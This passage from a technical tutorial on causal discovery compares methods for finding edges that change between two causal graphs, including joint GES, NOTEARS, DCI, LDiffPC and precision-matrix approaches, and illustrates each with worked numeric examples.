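With two datasets of n observations each, Wang, Segarra and Uhler's penalty for a small, fixed number of variables is ½ ln n per edge. A shared arrow like the one above now gains 2 × 0.0465 per observation but is penalized only once, so the gain equals the penalty at about 15 observations per dataset instead of 40. At 40, the search selects the arrow with probability 0.86, up from one half, and then adds it to the candidate set for both graphs. For an arrow in only one dataset, as in variant 1, the gain still equals the penalty at 40.

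The lower penalty also admits more false edges. If A had no direct effect on C in either dataset, the edge A → C would still enter the union with probability 1/√n, or 16% at 40 observations, compared with 11% for entering at least one of two graphs learned separately. The lasso step would then have to remove it. In variant 1, the lasso step must also remove A → C from dataset 1, because the union includes the edge for both datasets.

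The method assumes that the graphs share an order. Wang, Segarra and Uhler prove that if the graphs also overlap heavily and the weights meet further conditions, the best-scoring solution has an error bound that shrinks with the total number of observations rather than the number per dataset. The estimated order may still be wrong, and the bound does not cover the greedy search.

Their simulations split 600 observations of 100 variables equally among three or five graphs. The graphs shared about 100 edges, and each had 30 more of its own. Over 100 repetitions, the graphs learned by joint GES generally needed fewer edges added, deleted or reversed to match the true graphs than those learned by separate GES. Joint GES did worse at the smallest penalty tried. This fits the theory, which requires a larger penalty when the graphs overlap too little. But the simulations measured errors in each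 graph, not in the difference between graphs.

Wang, Segarra and Uhler also compared ovarian cancer subtype C1, whose patients have lower survival, with the five other subtypes, using 76 genes involved in programmed cell death. They combined every method with stability selection, which repeats the analysis on subsamples and keeps the edges that recur. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

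| Method | Edges in C1 (83 patients) | Edges in the other subtypes (168 patients) | Edges in both | Edges in only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint GES | 50 | 73 | 48 | 27 |
| Separate GES | 68 | 101 | 32 | 105 |
| Separate PC | 14 | 30 | 9 | 26 |

An analyst would report 105 changed edges using separate GES, 27 using joint GES and 26 using separate PC. The count for separate PC is low only because it finds few edges. About three quarters of the edges it finds are in only one graph, compared with about a third for joint GES.

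The true number of changes is unknown, and the larger overlap under joint GES is not evidence that the method is right, because its penalty favours overlap. C1 has fewer edges under all three methods. Wang, Segarra and Uhler suggest that it may lack links that matter for survival, but C1 also has half as many patients, and lower statistical power alone would produce fewer edges.

### Charging for changed weights

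Joint GES charges for the presence of an edge and doesn't care whether its weight is the same in both datasets. In variant 3, it has no reason to pull the estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 for B → C together, or to report them as different. A fused penalty acts on the weights themselves:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i,j}\left(|B^{(1)}_{ij}| + |B^{(2)}_{ij}|\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} |B^{(1)}_{ij} - B^{(2)}_{ij}|.$$

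The first sum favours few edges and the second favours few changes. Suppose the second sum moves each estimate by up to 0.05 towards its counterpart in the other dataset. Estimates less than 0.1 apart become equal, so the edge drops out of the difference graph. The estimates for variant 3 become 0.55 and 0.85, so the change is still detected but underestimated.

Statisticians developed fused penalties for undirected networks, where each pair of variables has one weight per dataset. In a causal graph, the weights depend on the order of the variables, so the penalty makes sense only if both graphs use the same order. Shojaie also questions whether joint estimation is worth the effort when only the differences matter, because it still has to learn all the structure the networks share.

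### Bayesian priors over several graphs

A Bayesian method puts the preference for similar graphs into a prior. Suppose the prior makes "A → C in dataset 2 only" 49 times less probable than "A → C in neither". This adds a penalty of ln 49, or 3.9, on the scale of the BIC table, and variant 1 needs about 84 more observations to outweigh it. The method gives a probability for each edge in each dataset, which shows how close the decision to include or omit that edge was. *Bayesian joint inference for multiple directed acyclic graphs* (2020) proves that, with such a joint prior and enough data, the posterior selects the right edges in all groups at once.

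Most of these joint methods rule out reversed arrows. *Bayesian Learning of Spatially Heterogeneous Causal Structure in Spatial Transcriptomics* (Back and Choi, 2026) presents SpaDAG, which allows them. SpaDAG compares regions of one tissue section, using the activity of many genes measured at known locations. It divides the section into triangles and gives each triangle its own causal graph. The arrows must be free of loops only within each triangle, so an arrow can point one way in a tumour and the other way next to it. Each possible arrow has its own prior, which makes the arrow's presence similar at nearby locations.

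SpaDAG determines edge directions without a shared order by assuming that each gene's noise variance is constant across the tissue while the weights vary. In variant 3 of the running example, the true model B → C changes only a weight, and C's noise variance stays at 1. A model with C → B would need B's noise variance to fall from 1.16 to 0.70, so this assumption rules it out. Back and Choi concede that noise levels may well vary in real tissue, because sequencing depth and the mix of cells differ between spots.

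Back and Choi simulated 50 triangles with some reversed arrows, using 50 genes and 500 locations as the baseline and varying each number in turn. SpaDAG found 62–96% of the true connections, depending on the setting, and oriented 97–98% of those correctly. Joint GES correctly oriented only 53–55% of the true connections it found, little better than chance, but its assumption of a shared order was false here. SpaDAG also did better when that assumption held. The comparison favoured SpaDAG because the data came from its own model and the baseline leaves about 10 observations per triangle, which is very little for methods that don't use the neighbouring triangles. When they built the triangles from the observed locations instead of using the true ones, SpaDAG's F1 score (which combines the share of true edges found with the share of reported edges that are true) fell from 0.86 to 0.72. Even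 perfect knowledge of the graphs would have given at most 0.89 on those triangles.

In data on 49 genes at 1,885 spots spanning a kidney tumour and the tissue beside it, SpaDAG selected 45 arrows somewhere in the tumour and 30 somewhere in the neighbouring epithelium, with only two in common. The arrow between one pair of genes, EPAS1 and HGF, reversed. In six tumour triangles, the arrow from EPAS1 to HGF had a posterior probability near 1, while in two triangles outside the tumour the opposite arrow had a probability of about 0.76. The evidence for a reversal is therefore limited by the weaker result outside the tumour.

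As a control, Back and Choi shuffled the locations once and refitted the model, and 68 of the 78 arrows selected anywhere in the section disappeared from every triangle. This is good evidence that the prior alone does not produce the local patterns. It doesn't show that 71 arrows really differ between tumour and epithelium, because an arrow can pass the selection threshold in one region and narrowly miss it in the other, as in subtraction.

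### Continuous optimisation and the problem of scale

GES changes one edge at a time. NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced, adjusts all the weights together. It solves

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert X - XW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W\circ W}\right) - d = 0,$$

where X holds the data, W is the matrix of weights, d is the number of variables, and W∘W squares each entry of W. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second keeps the graph sparse.

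The function h replaces the search over loop-free graphs. The diagonal of the k-th power of W∘W adds up all routes of k arrows that return to their start, and the matrix exponential combines the routes of every length. If the graph has no loops, h is zero. For two variables with weights a and b in opposite directions, h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Because h is smooth, a standard optimiser can push it towards zero. Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that the optimiser reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best graph.

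Squared error, unlike BIC, is not score equivalent. In dataset 1, the leftover variances add up to 3 for the true graph, 3.18 for C → B → A and 3.25 for A ← B → C. Minimising squared error therefore picks the true graph from three that no independence test can tell apart. This works because the three noise variances happen to be equal in the units of the data. If we record C in a unit ten times larger, its values shrink tenfold, and the sums become 2.01 for the true graph and 1.79 for C → B → A, so squared error picks the graph with every arrow reversed. The change of unit shifts every graph's BIC by the same amount, so the ranking by BIC stays the same.

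In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed that this property explains much of the success of NOTEARS on simulated data. In typical simulations, each variable is the sum of its causes' effects and its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. They measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the variable they start from. A value of 0.5 means that variance is uninformative about the causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations but only 0.57 in a real dataset of protein measurements.

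Reisach and colleagues also built a deliberately naive baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS and its successor GOLEM, which uses a Gaussian likelihood. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM failed to recover even the equivalence class. High scores on unscaled simulations are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real data. Rescaling the simulations doesn't fully fix the problem, because correlations between neighbours also tend to grow along a simulated chain.

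Sensitivity to units does more harm in a comparison of two datasets than in a benchmark, because it can create false differences between the graphs. If one laboratory records C in the original unit and another in the larger one, an analyst who runs a least-squares method on each dataset could find every arrow reversed from one graph to the other, even though the causal relationships are the same. PC with correlation tests and GES with BIC do not have this problem.

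Scaling the variables to variance 1 separately in each dataset, the obvious remedy, can make an unchanged weight appear to differ. In the noise-only case from the first section, it replaces the unchanged weight of B → C with the correlation between B and C, which differs between the datasets. Dividing each variable by the same constant in both datasets avoids this problem. If the two instruments have no known common unit, the analyst can compare only which edges are present, not their weights.

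### Making the dataset label a variable

One can also avoid learning two graphs by stacking the datasets into one table. Pooling the rows alone can mislead, because two unrelated variables that both have higher averages in dataset 2 will be correlated in the pooled table. To prevent this, one adds a column D that records which dataset each row came from and treats D as a variable that can affect the others but cannot be affected by them. An arrow from D to a variable then means that the variable's mechanism differs between the datasets.

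Joint causal inference is a general framework for this approach and can represent several experimental conditions with several such variables. CD-NOD, which handles data whose mechanisms vary between groups or over time, uses the group label or time index as D. UT-IGSP treats one dataset as the baseline and the other as the result of an intervention on unknown variables, then searches jointly for a sparse graph and the intervention's targets.

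In variant 3, A and B have the same distribution in both datasets, so D is independent of them. D and C are dependent no matter what we condition on, so the pooled graph contains D → C. All variables have mean zero in both datasets, so D is uncorrelated with C and the test must compare whole distributions. The label also helps orient edges. B and D are independent and both are adjacent to C, so C is a collider and we can orient B → C, which we couldn't do from either dataset alone.

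But the pooled graph contains the same arrow D → C in all four variants and in the noise-only case. The arrow shows that the mechanism of C changed, but not whether the change was in A → C, B → C or the noise. Pooling therefore finds variables whose mechanisms changed, rather than the edges that changed. This still narrows the search, because any changed edge must point to C. The analyst can then regress C on its parents in each dataset and compare the coefficients. The usual versions also assume one loop-free graph for the whole table, so they cannot represent an arrow that reverses between datasets.

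Song and colleagues use a related design without a label column. In one application, they compared two stages of the cells that insulate nerve fibres in the mouse brain, using data on 263 genes in 5,282 cells. They learned a single graph from both stages with IMaGES, a version of GES for several datasets, and fitted a separate model to each stage. They scored each gene by how much the change in its mechanism contributed to the difference between the stages, and kept the top 38 as candidates for intervention.

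In simulations of COAST, using the graph made such a ranking more accurate. With ten intervened variables out of 100, COAST's top ten contained 95% of the right ones, while the top ten ranked by how far each variable's own distribution had shifted contained only 24%, because an intervention also shifts everything downstream. However, these interventions set variables directly, and such changes are easier to locate than a different weight on one incoming arrow.

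## Testing directly for changed regression coefficients

All the methods so far learn at least one full graph before comparing any coefficients. Difference Causal Inference (DCI), which Wang and colleagues introduced, compares coefficients without building either graph. It assumes a shared order but doesn't need that order as input. For each pair of variables, it searches many regressions for one in which the coefficient is the same in both datasets.

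DCI starts with a set of candidate edges, deletes those it finds unchanged between the two datasets, and then determines the directions of the rest.

### Candidate edges from the precision matrix

The simplest starting point is the complete graph. The Uhler Lab distributes DCI through the Python package causaldag, which includes an example that starts this way with 8 variables and 10,000 observations. With more variables, it takes less computation to start from the pairs whose entries differ between the two precision matrices.

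The precision matrix Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In Gaussian data, the entry for two variables is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. If we number the variables in the shared order, with i before j, the entries follow from the weights and noise variances:

$$\Theta_{ij} = -\frac{B_{ij}}{\sigma_j^2} + \sum_{k>j}\frac{B_{ik}B_{jk}}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad \Theta_{ii} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} + \sum_{k>i}\frac{B_{ik}^2}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

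The first term of Θ_ij comes from the direct effect of i on j. The sum runs over the variables that i and j both affect. It appears because Θ_ij reflects the dependence between i and j given all the other variables, and conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, as with the power cut and the disk failure.

| Precision entry | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2, variant 1 | Dataset 2, variant 3 |
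|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| A and C | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| A with itself | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.64 |
| B with itself | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| C with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In variant 1, the entry for A and B changes from −0.8 to −0.6, although the effect of A on B is 0.8 in both datasets. A and B now have a common effect, C, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the entry. An analyst who compared only precision matrices would report two changed links, A – B and A – C, and the first would be wrong. In variant 3, the analyst would report only B – C, which is correct.

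Every edge of the difference graph joins a pair of variables whose precision matrix entry differs between the datasets, unless two changes in the formula happen to cancel. Most of the other pairs whose entries differ are causes of the same variable. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened in their ovarian cancer data, where an undirected method linked the genes COMP and BMP7, but DCI found an arrow from each of them to a third gene, ID1.

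The analyst has to estimate these differing pairs from data. For many variables, Wang and colleagues recommend KLIEP, which estimates the difference between two undirected networks without estimating either network. For few variables, they give a method that first tests which off-diagonal entries are non-zero in each dataset and compares the two patterns, then tests whether the entries that are non-zero in both are equal. Comparing the patterns is a form of subtraction, so it has the error problem described earlier. The problem does less harm here because DCI can still delete a false line with a few extra tests. But if the starting graph lacks a line for an edge that changed, no later step can restore it.

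### Deleting the edges that did not change

Let $\beta_{i,j|S}$ be the coefficient of i when we regress j on i and a set of other variables S. DCI deletes the line i – j if it finds any S for which this coefficient is the same in both datasets. Either variable could be the effect because the order is unknown, so Wang and colleagues' proof allows a deletion based on either $\beta_{i,j|S}$ or $\beta_{j,i|S}$.

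The table shows every coefficient for variant 1, with the value in dataset 1 followed by the value in dataset 2. "Forward" means the later variable in the order A, B, C is the regression's outcome variable.

| Pair | Other variable in the regression | Forward coefficient | Backward coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | none | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.49, 0.49 |
| A – B | C | 0.64, 0.48 | 0.49, 0.33 |
| A – C | none | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.28, 0.42 |
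| A – C | B | 0, 0.40 | 0, 0.22 |
| B – C | none | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.60 |
| B – C | A | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.40 |

If DCI starts from the complete graph, it deletes A – B because the regression without C gives 0.80 in both datasets. It deletes B – C because the regression that includes A gives 0.50 in both. It keeps A – C because all four coefficients differ between the datasets, and this line is the skeleton of the true difference graph. Starting from the differing precision entries gives the same result with less work, because B – C is never a candidate.

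DCI also finds the changed edge in variant 3, which subtracting graphs cannot do. A – B again has a coefficient of 0.80 in both datasets, so DCI removes it. DCI also removes A – C, because the coefficient of A in the regression of C on A and B is zero in both. For B – C, the forward coefficient changes from 0.50 to 0.90 whether or not the regression includes A. The backward coefficient changes from 0.58 to 0.63 without A, and from 0.40 to 0.50 with A. DCI keeps B – C because all of these coefficients change.

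DCI tests each regression coefficient separately, so it can identify which ones changed. Earlier algorithms, which look for causal structure that stays the same across datasets, use a single test of whether all the coefficients in a regression are equal across datasets. In variant 1, regressing C on A and B gives coefficients (0, 0.5) in dataset 1 and (0.4, 0.5) in dataset 2. A joint test can detect that the pair changed, but not that the change is in A's coefficient. Wang and colleagues construct two pairs of models that have different difference graphs but that joint tests cannot distinguish.

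DCI also leaves some variables out of its regressions altogether. It draws S only from the changed variables, meaning those with at least one differing entry in their row of the precision matrix, including the diagonal. To see why this is safe, let M be the variables in a regression and R the remaining ones. The precision matrix of M on its own is

$$\Theta_M = \Theta_{M,M} - \Theta_{M,R}\,(\Theta_{R,R})^{-1}\,\Theta_{R,M},$$

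and it determines the coefficients, since $\beta_{i,j|S} = -(\Theta_M)_{ij}/(\Theta_M)_{jj}$ when M consists of i, j and S. If every variable in R has the same row in both precision matrices, the subtracted term is the same in both datasets. Leaving those variables out then neither creates a difference nor hides one. In variant 3, only B and C are changed variables, so DCI can ignore A completely.

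The skeleton is correct in the limit of large samples if no real change cancels out in any of the regressions. A change does cancel out in variant 4, where one of the backward coefficients is 0.40 in both datasets. DCI therefore deletes the changed edge B – C if it starts from the complete graph.

### The test for equal coefficients

With real data, DCI uses a test for each comparison. Suppose the datasets have n₁ and n₂ observations. For the regression of j on M = S ∪ {i}, let $\hat\sigma_k^2$ be the estimated residual variance in dataset k and $\hat\Sigma_k$ the sample covariance matrix of M. The test statistic is the squared difference of the coefficients divided by its estimated variance:

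$$T = \frac{\left(\hat\beta^{(1)}_{i,j|S} - \hat\beta^{(2)}_{i,j|S}\right)^2}{\left[\hat\sigma_1^2\,(n_1\hat\Sigma_1)^{-1} + \hat\sigma_2^2\,(n_2\hat\Sigma_2)^{-1}\right]_{ii}}.$$

If the true coefficients are equal, T approximately follows an F distribution with 1 and n₁ + n₂ − 2|S| − 2 degrees of freedom. T is the square of the z statistic used earlier on the union of two graphs, with a small-sample correction.

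The formula printed in the supplement to Wang and colleagues' paper inverts the whole matrix in the square brackets and then takes the entry for i, instead of taking the entry and dividing by it. The two versions agree when S is empty but generally not otherwise. For B – C given A in variant 1, the printed version gives 1.64 times the correct value, and a test at the 5% level would reject a true equality about 13% of the time. The derivation in the supplement leads to the form above, so implementations of DCI should use that form.

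DCI keeps a line only if every test rejects equality. For an unchanged pair, at least one of the tested coefficients is truly equal, so the probability of wrongly keeping the line is at most the significance level, whatever the power of the tests. Subtraction has no such limit, and it gave about 113 false differences in the earlier calculation with 100 variables and a level of 0.01. DCI would give at most about 49 on average among the 4,940 unchanged pairs, although all the tests from a complete graph of that size could not be run in practice.

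DCI deletes an edge if any one of its tests fails to reject, which lowers its power to find real changes. In variant 1, with 200 observations per dataset and a 5% level, the threshold for T is about 3.9. The forward test of A – C given B has a typical T of 0.16/0.0164, or 9.8, and detects the change about 88% of the time. An analyst who knew the order would need only this test. DCI also runs the backward test without B, which compares 0.28 with 0.42 and has a typical T of only 4.0. This test fails to reject about half the time, and DCI then deletes the edge even if the forward test detected the change.

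### Orienting edges with residual variances

DCI finds edge directions by comparing residual variances between the two datasets. Let $\sigma^2_{j|S}$ be the residual variance after regressing variable $j$ on a set of variables $S$. For each $j$ with an undirected edge, DCI looks for a set $S$ that makes $\sigma^2_{j|S}$ the same in both datasets. It then directs $i \to j$ for every neighbour $i$ in $S$, and $j \to i$ for every neighbour $i$ outside $S$.

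S must contain the parents whose effects on j changed, because omitting one would leave different amounts of its influence in the two residuals. S must also exclude any child that j affects differently in the two datasets, because such a child carries different amounts of information about j and including it would reduce the residual variance by different amounts.

In variant 1, A has variance 1 in both datasets, so its residual variance is the same in both when the regression set is empty. Because C is not in that set, DCI directs A → C. Starting with C gives the same direction. The variance of C rises from 1.41 to 1.89, but its residual variance given A is 1.25 in both datasets, and this regression set contains A. In variant 3, B has variance 1.64 in both datasets, so DCI directs B → C. PC could not orient the edge in either variant.

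The test divides one estimated residual variance by the other. If the true variances are equal, the ratio follows an F distribution with n₁ − |S| − 1 and n₂ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. After these tests, DCI orients any remaining undirected edge i – j as i → j if a directed path already leads from i to j, since the opposite direction would create a cycle.

Wang and colleagues prove that DCI orients all of a variable's edges in the difference graph if the variable's noise variance is the same in both datasets, so it recovers every arrow if no noise variance changes. As before, the proof assumes that real changes don't cancel out, here in the residual variances. If the noise of C also changed in variant 1, DCI would still orient the edge between A and C using A. The edge would stay undirected only if the noise of both A and C changed. Changes in noise affect the first stage less, because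 regressing a variable on all its parents recovers the edge weights whatever the noise variances are.

Small samples are more dangerous for this step than for the previous one, because DCI orients an edge when it *fails* to find a difference in variance, and a small sample makes a real difference easier to miss. Suppose a program is given variant 1 with 100 observations per dataset, begins with C and tries the empty set first. The variances 1.41 and 1.89 differ, but the test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 70% of the time. The program would then conclude that the empty set works for C and direct the edge backwards, as C → A. With 1,000 observations per dataset, this would almost never happen. An analyst with a few hundred observations should therefore trust the skeleton more than the arrowheads, or check that both ends of an edge give the same direction.

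### Standardising each dataset separately

Many analysts rescale every variable to variance 1 before fitting regressions. Doing so separately in each dataset breaks both stages of DCI. A standardised coefficient equals the original weight times the ratio of two standard deviations, and this ratio can differ between the datasets even when the weight does not.

In variant 1, the weight from B to C is 0.5 and B's standard deviation is 1.28 in both datasets. The standard deviation of C rises from 1.19 to 1.37 because A now affects C too. The standardised weight from B to C therefore falls from 0.5 × 1.28/1.19 = 0.54 to 0.5 × 1.28/1.37 = 0.47. The other three standardised coefficients for this pair also change, so with enough data DCI keeps B – C and reports a change that did not occur. More observations make this error more likely.

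The orientation step fails completely because every standardised variable has variance 1 in both datasets, so the empty set passes the test for all of them. Testing A would give A → C, testing C would give C → A, and neither result would be evidence about causes.

Subtracting each dataset's own mean is harmless because it doesn't affect the coefficients. Dividing a variable by the same constant in both datasets, such as its standard deviation in dataset 1, is also harmless.

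### DCI against PC and GES in simulations

Wang and colleagues compared DCI with subtracting graphs learned separately by PC or GES. The first simulations had 10 variables, each with three neighbours on average, and 1,000 or 10,000 observations. They drew the weights in the first model uniformly between 0.25 and 1 in absolute value. To make the second model, they removed each edge with probability 0.1 and added each missing one with probability 0.1. On average, the first graph had 15 edges and these steps changed 4 or 5, so the difference was not especially small.

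Each method was scored by how often it recovered the difference graph exactly, over 100 pairs of models per setting. DCI did better than both forms of subtraction, whether DCI started from the complete graph or from the tests on precision matrices. This held for the skeleton alone and for the skeleton with its arrows.

Subtraction worked better with PC than with GES, which surprised Wang and colleagues because GES is usually more likely to recover a single graph exactly. Their explanation is that PC gets more graphs wrong, but its wrong graphs tend to be closer to the truth, and two slightly wrong graphs can still have the correct difference.

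Another set of simulations raised the noise variance of some variables from 1 to a random value between 1.25 and 2. As the number of such variables grew, DCI could orient fewer edges, but its skeleton was no less accurate. Both results agree with the theory.

The larger simulations had 100 variables with an average of 10 neighbours, and only 300 observations. About 25 of the 500 edges (5%) changed, half by appearing and half by disappearing. Exact recovery is unrealistic here, so Wang and colleagues compared the share of true changes found with the share of false ones over a range of settings. DCI again outperformed PC and GES, and it did about equally well whether it started from KLIEP or from the tests on precision matrices. When 10% of the edges changed, DCI's lead was slightly smaller, as one would expect of a method that relies on the difference being small.

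These results are good evidence that DCI beats plain subtraction when DCI's assumptions hold. Every simulated pair shared an order, and in the main comparisons every noise variance was 1, the case in which DCI can orient all edges. Wang and colleagues simulated only edges that appear or disappear. This was fair to PC and GES, but it didn't test DCI's main addition, which is detecting changed weights. They also didn't compare DCI with testing coefficients on the union of two learned graphs, which can detect changed weights too and needs far fewer tests.

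### LDiffPC and diff-separation

PC avoids most of its tests by conditioning only on current neighbours, but DCI has no such shortcut. In 2018, Wang and colleagues left open whether a similar method could reduce the number of tests in DCI. Bystrova and Devijver address this question with LDiffPC, an algorithm from June 2026 that follows the steps of PC but tests whether regression coefficients are equal instead of testing for independence.

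They first use diff-separation, their counterpart to d-separation, to determine which regression coefficients should be equal in both datasets if the noise distributions are also equal. Diff-separation uses the paths in the union of the two causal graphs, because the difference graph leaves out unchanged edges that may carry a change from one variable to another.

Some paths can carry a difference between the datasets unless the conditioning set blocks them. Bystrova and Devijver call a path diff-relevant if it contains a changed edge or if one of its intermediate variables lies downstream of a changed edge. In the second case, even if all the path's own edges are unchanged, the variance of the intermediate variable may differ between the datasets, and so may the dependence that passes through it.

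In other cases, conditioning on a variable creates the difference. In variant 3, regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 0.80 in both datasets. If we add C to the regression, the coefficient of A is 0.64 in dataset 1 and 0.44 in dataset 2. The path A → B is the same in both datasets, but the effect of B on its descendant C differs. Bystrova and Devijver call such a path conditionally diff-relevant. They list two other ways it can arise, through a conditioned descendant of a collider or through a conditioned variable connected to a non-collider on the path. In each case, the conditioned variable has a changed edge pointing into it.

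A set diff-separates two variables if it blocks all the diff-relevant paths between them and all the paths that become relevant by conditioning on the set. In variant 1, two paths connect A and B: the unchanged arrow A → B, and A → C ← B, which contains a changed edge. The empty set blocks the second path at the collider C, so it diff-separates A and B, and the coefficient is 0.80 in both datasets. Conditioning on C opens that path, and the coefficient changes from 0.64 to 0.48 between the datasets. An unchanged arrow and the path B ← A → C connect B and C. Conditioning on A blocks that path, so A diff-separates B and C. No set can diff-separate A and C, because the arrow between them has changed.

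Unlike d-separation, diff-separation can hold between variables that directly affect each other, so PC's shortcut fails. In PC, a variable's parents stay among its neighbours. An algorithm that learns a difference graph should delete the lines to parents whose effects did not change, but it may still need those parents later.

The failure occurs in a chain of four variables, W → X → Y → Z, in which only the weight of X → Y changes. The algorithm first deletes the lines W – X and Y – Z, because their coefficients are equal without conditioning. It then deletes W – Y after conditioning on X, and X – Z after conditioning on Y. If it tests W – Z last, it keeps that line as a false change, because the coefficient of W in the regression of Z changes unless the regression includes X or Y, and neither is still a neighbour of W or Z.

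PC-stable would avoid this error because it updates the lists of neighbours later. But Bystrova and Devijver give an example with six variables in which a pair needs three conditioning variables, and some of these are no longer neighbours when the algorithm needs them. LDiffPC therefore goes through all subsets of the other variables, smallest first. This avoids missing a necessary conditioning set but loses PC's main computational saving. With 20 variables, each truly changed pair requires testing 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, conditioning sets. DCI can test far fewer because it chooses conditioning variables only from the changed variables.

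To orient edges, LDiffPC applies PC's collider step and orientation rules to the lines that remain, using as each pair's separating set the set that made its coefficients equal. Suppose dataset 2 combined variants 1 and 3, with C = 0.4A + 0.9B + noise. LDiffPC would keep the lines A – C and B – C and delete A – B with an empty separating set. It would then correctly direct both edges into C. PC could orient neither edge in dataset 2, because A and B are joined by a line there. The difference graph omits that line because it is unchanged.

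In variant 1 itself, only A – C remains. LDiffPC leaves it undirected because there is no second line to form a collider with it, while DCI uses the equal variance of A to direct it. The same happens to the single changed edge in variant 3. Bystrova and Devijver describe LDiffPC as sound and complete, but their theorem establishes only that the skeleton and the reported arrows are correct, not that the algorithm finds every arrow the data could determine. Their result linking diff-separation to equal coefficients assumes that all noise distributions are unchanged. DCI can orient every edge in that case, provided no changes cancel, so LDiffPC has no advantage in finding directions.

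The theory also has a gap, because Bystrova and Devijver prove that diff-separation is symmetric in X and Y, while a regression coefficient depends on which variable is regressed on the other. Suppose the weight of W → X rises from 0 to 1 while X → Y stays at 1, and all noise variances are 1. The empty set diff-separates X and Y, so by their proposition neither coefficient should change. The coefficient of X in the regression of Y does stay at 1, but the coefficient of Y in the regression of X rises from 0.50 to 0.67. An implementation could try both directions and accept either equality, as DCI does, but it would then also make the false deletion in variant 4.

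Bystrova and Devijver suggest testing whether the coefficients are equal with either the F-test or a permutation test. The permutation test pools the rows of both datasets, reassigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the difference in coefficients. The p-value should be the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large in absolute value as the real one. The printed formula compares signed differences instead, so it would give a p-value near 1 when a coefficient rises from dataset 1 to dataset 2, as in variants 1 and 3.

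The random reassignment in a permutation test makes the groups alike in every respect, not just in the coefficient being tested. This can distort the test when the datasets differ in size and residual variance. Suppose one dataset has 100 observations with residual variance 4 and the other has 1,000 with residual variance 1, while the coefficient and the variance of the regressor are the same in both. A permutation test at the 5% level would report a change about 25% of the time. The F-test largely avoids this problem because it estimates the two variances separately, so it is the safer choice for comparing a small diseased sample with a large healthy one.

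The June 2026 version of the paper contains no experiments on simulated or real data, so there is no evidence yet of how LDiffPC performs with imperfect tests. DCI was evaluated in simulations in 2018.

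## Using precision matrices and changed variables to find changed edges

DCI runs so many regressions partly because it isn't given the order of the variables. If an analyst knew that A came before B and C, they could skip all the backward regressions. Ghoshal and Honorio first recover an order from the difference between the two precision matrices, then use it to direct edges and delete false ones. Other methods first look for the variables whose mechanisms shifted. Any changed edge must point to one of those variables, and this approach also works for nonlinear effects.

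### Removing variables whose diagonal entry does not change

A variable's diagonal precision entry depends only on its own noise variance, its effects on other variables and the noise variances of those variables. If no noise variance changes, the entry can therefore change only when one of the variable's effects on other variables changes. In variant 1, A gains an effect of 0.4 on C. This changes the equation for C, but C's diagonal entry stays at 1. A's entry rises by 0.4² = 0.16, from 1.64 to 1.80.

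Let Δ be the precision matrix of dataset 2 minus that of dataset 1. For variant 1, with the variables in the order A, B, C,

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & 0.2 & -0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Ghoshal, Bello and Honorio (2019), in *Direct Learning with Guarantees of the Difference DAG Between Structural Equation Models*, a revised version of the same paper, find the changed edges from Δ in four steps:

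1. Drop every variable whose whole row in Δ is zero. Variant 1 has none.
2. Put the variables with a zero diagonal entry at the end of the order, remove them, estimate Δ again for the remaining variables, and repeat. In variant 1, B and C go in the first round, so A comes first in the order.
3. For every non-zero off-diagonal entry of Δ, draw an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one. Ignore pairs that went in the same round. This gives A → B and A → C.
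4. For each arrow, estimate Δ again with different sets of later variables left out, and delete the arrow if its entry becomes zero. Without C, the precision matrix of A and B is the same in both datasets, so A → B goes. Without B, the entry for A and C is −0.32 in dataset 1 and −0.64 in dataset 2, so A → C stays.

The procedure finds the correct edge and direction. Step 2 can remove B even though B affects C, because that effect is the same in both datasets. The order is therefore consistent with the difference graph, but it may not be a causal order for either full graph.

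In variant 3, A's row is zero, so step 1 drops A. C's diagonal entry stays at 1 while B's rises from 1.25 to 1.81, which gives B → C. Variant 4 works the same way, but when DCI starts from the complete graph, it deletes that variant's changed edge.

The method never estimates the weights of either model. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two covariance matrices, then

$$\Sigma_1 \Delta\, \Sigma_2 = \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2,$$

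and an analyst who knew both matrices exactly could solve this for Δ. With real data, Ghoshal and Honorio use an estimator that Sihai Zhao, Tony Cai and Hongzhe Li introduced in 2014. It looks for the Δ with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies the equation to within a chosen tolerance. This favours a difference with few non-zero entries and puts no penalty on the two networks themselves, which can be dense.

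Step 4 needs fewer comparisons than DCI because it leaves out only later variables, while DCI tries subsets of all the changed variables. The number can still grow exponentially. If 20 variables come after A in the order, confirming one of A's arrows could take 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) estimates of Δ.

### Where the diagonal entries mislead

The diagonal entry contains squared effects, so it stays the same when an effect only changes sign. Suppose the effect of B on C goes from 0.5 to −0.5. B's diagonal entry is 1.25 in both datasets, so B and C go in the same round, step 3 ignores the pair, and the method misses the change. DCI would find this edge easily, since the coefficient of B in the regression of C goes from 0.5 to −0.5. Ghoshal and Honorio's guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that whenever an edge changes, the diagonal entry of its cause changes too.

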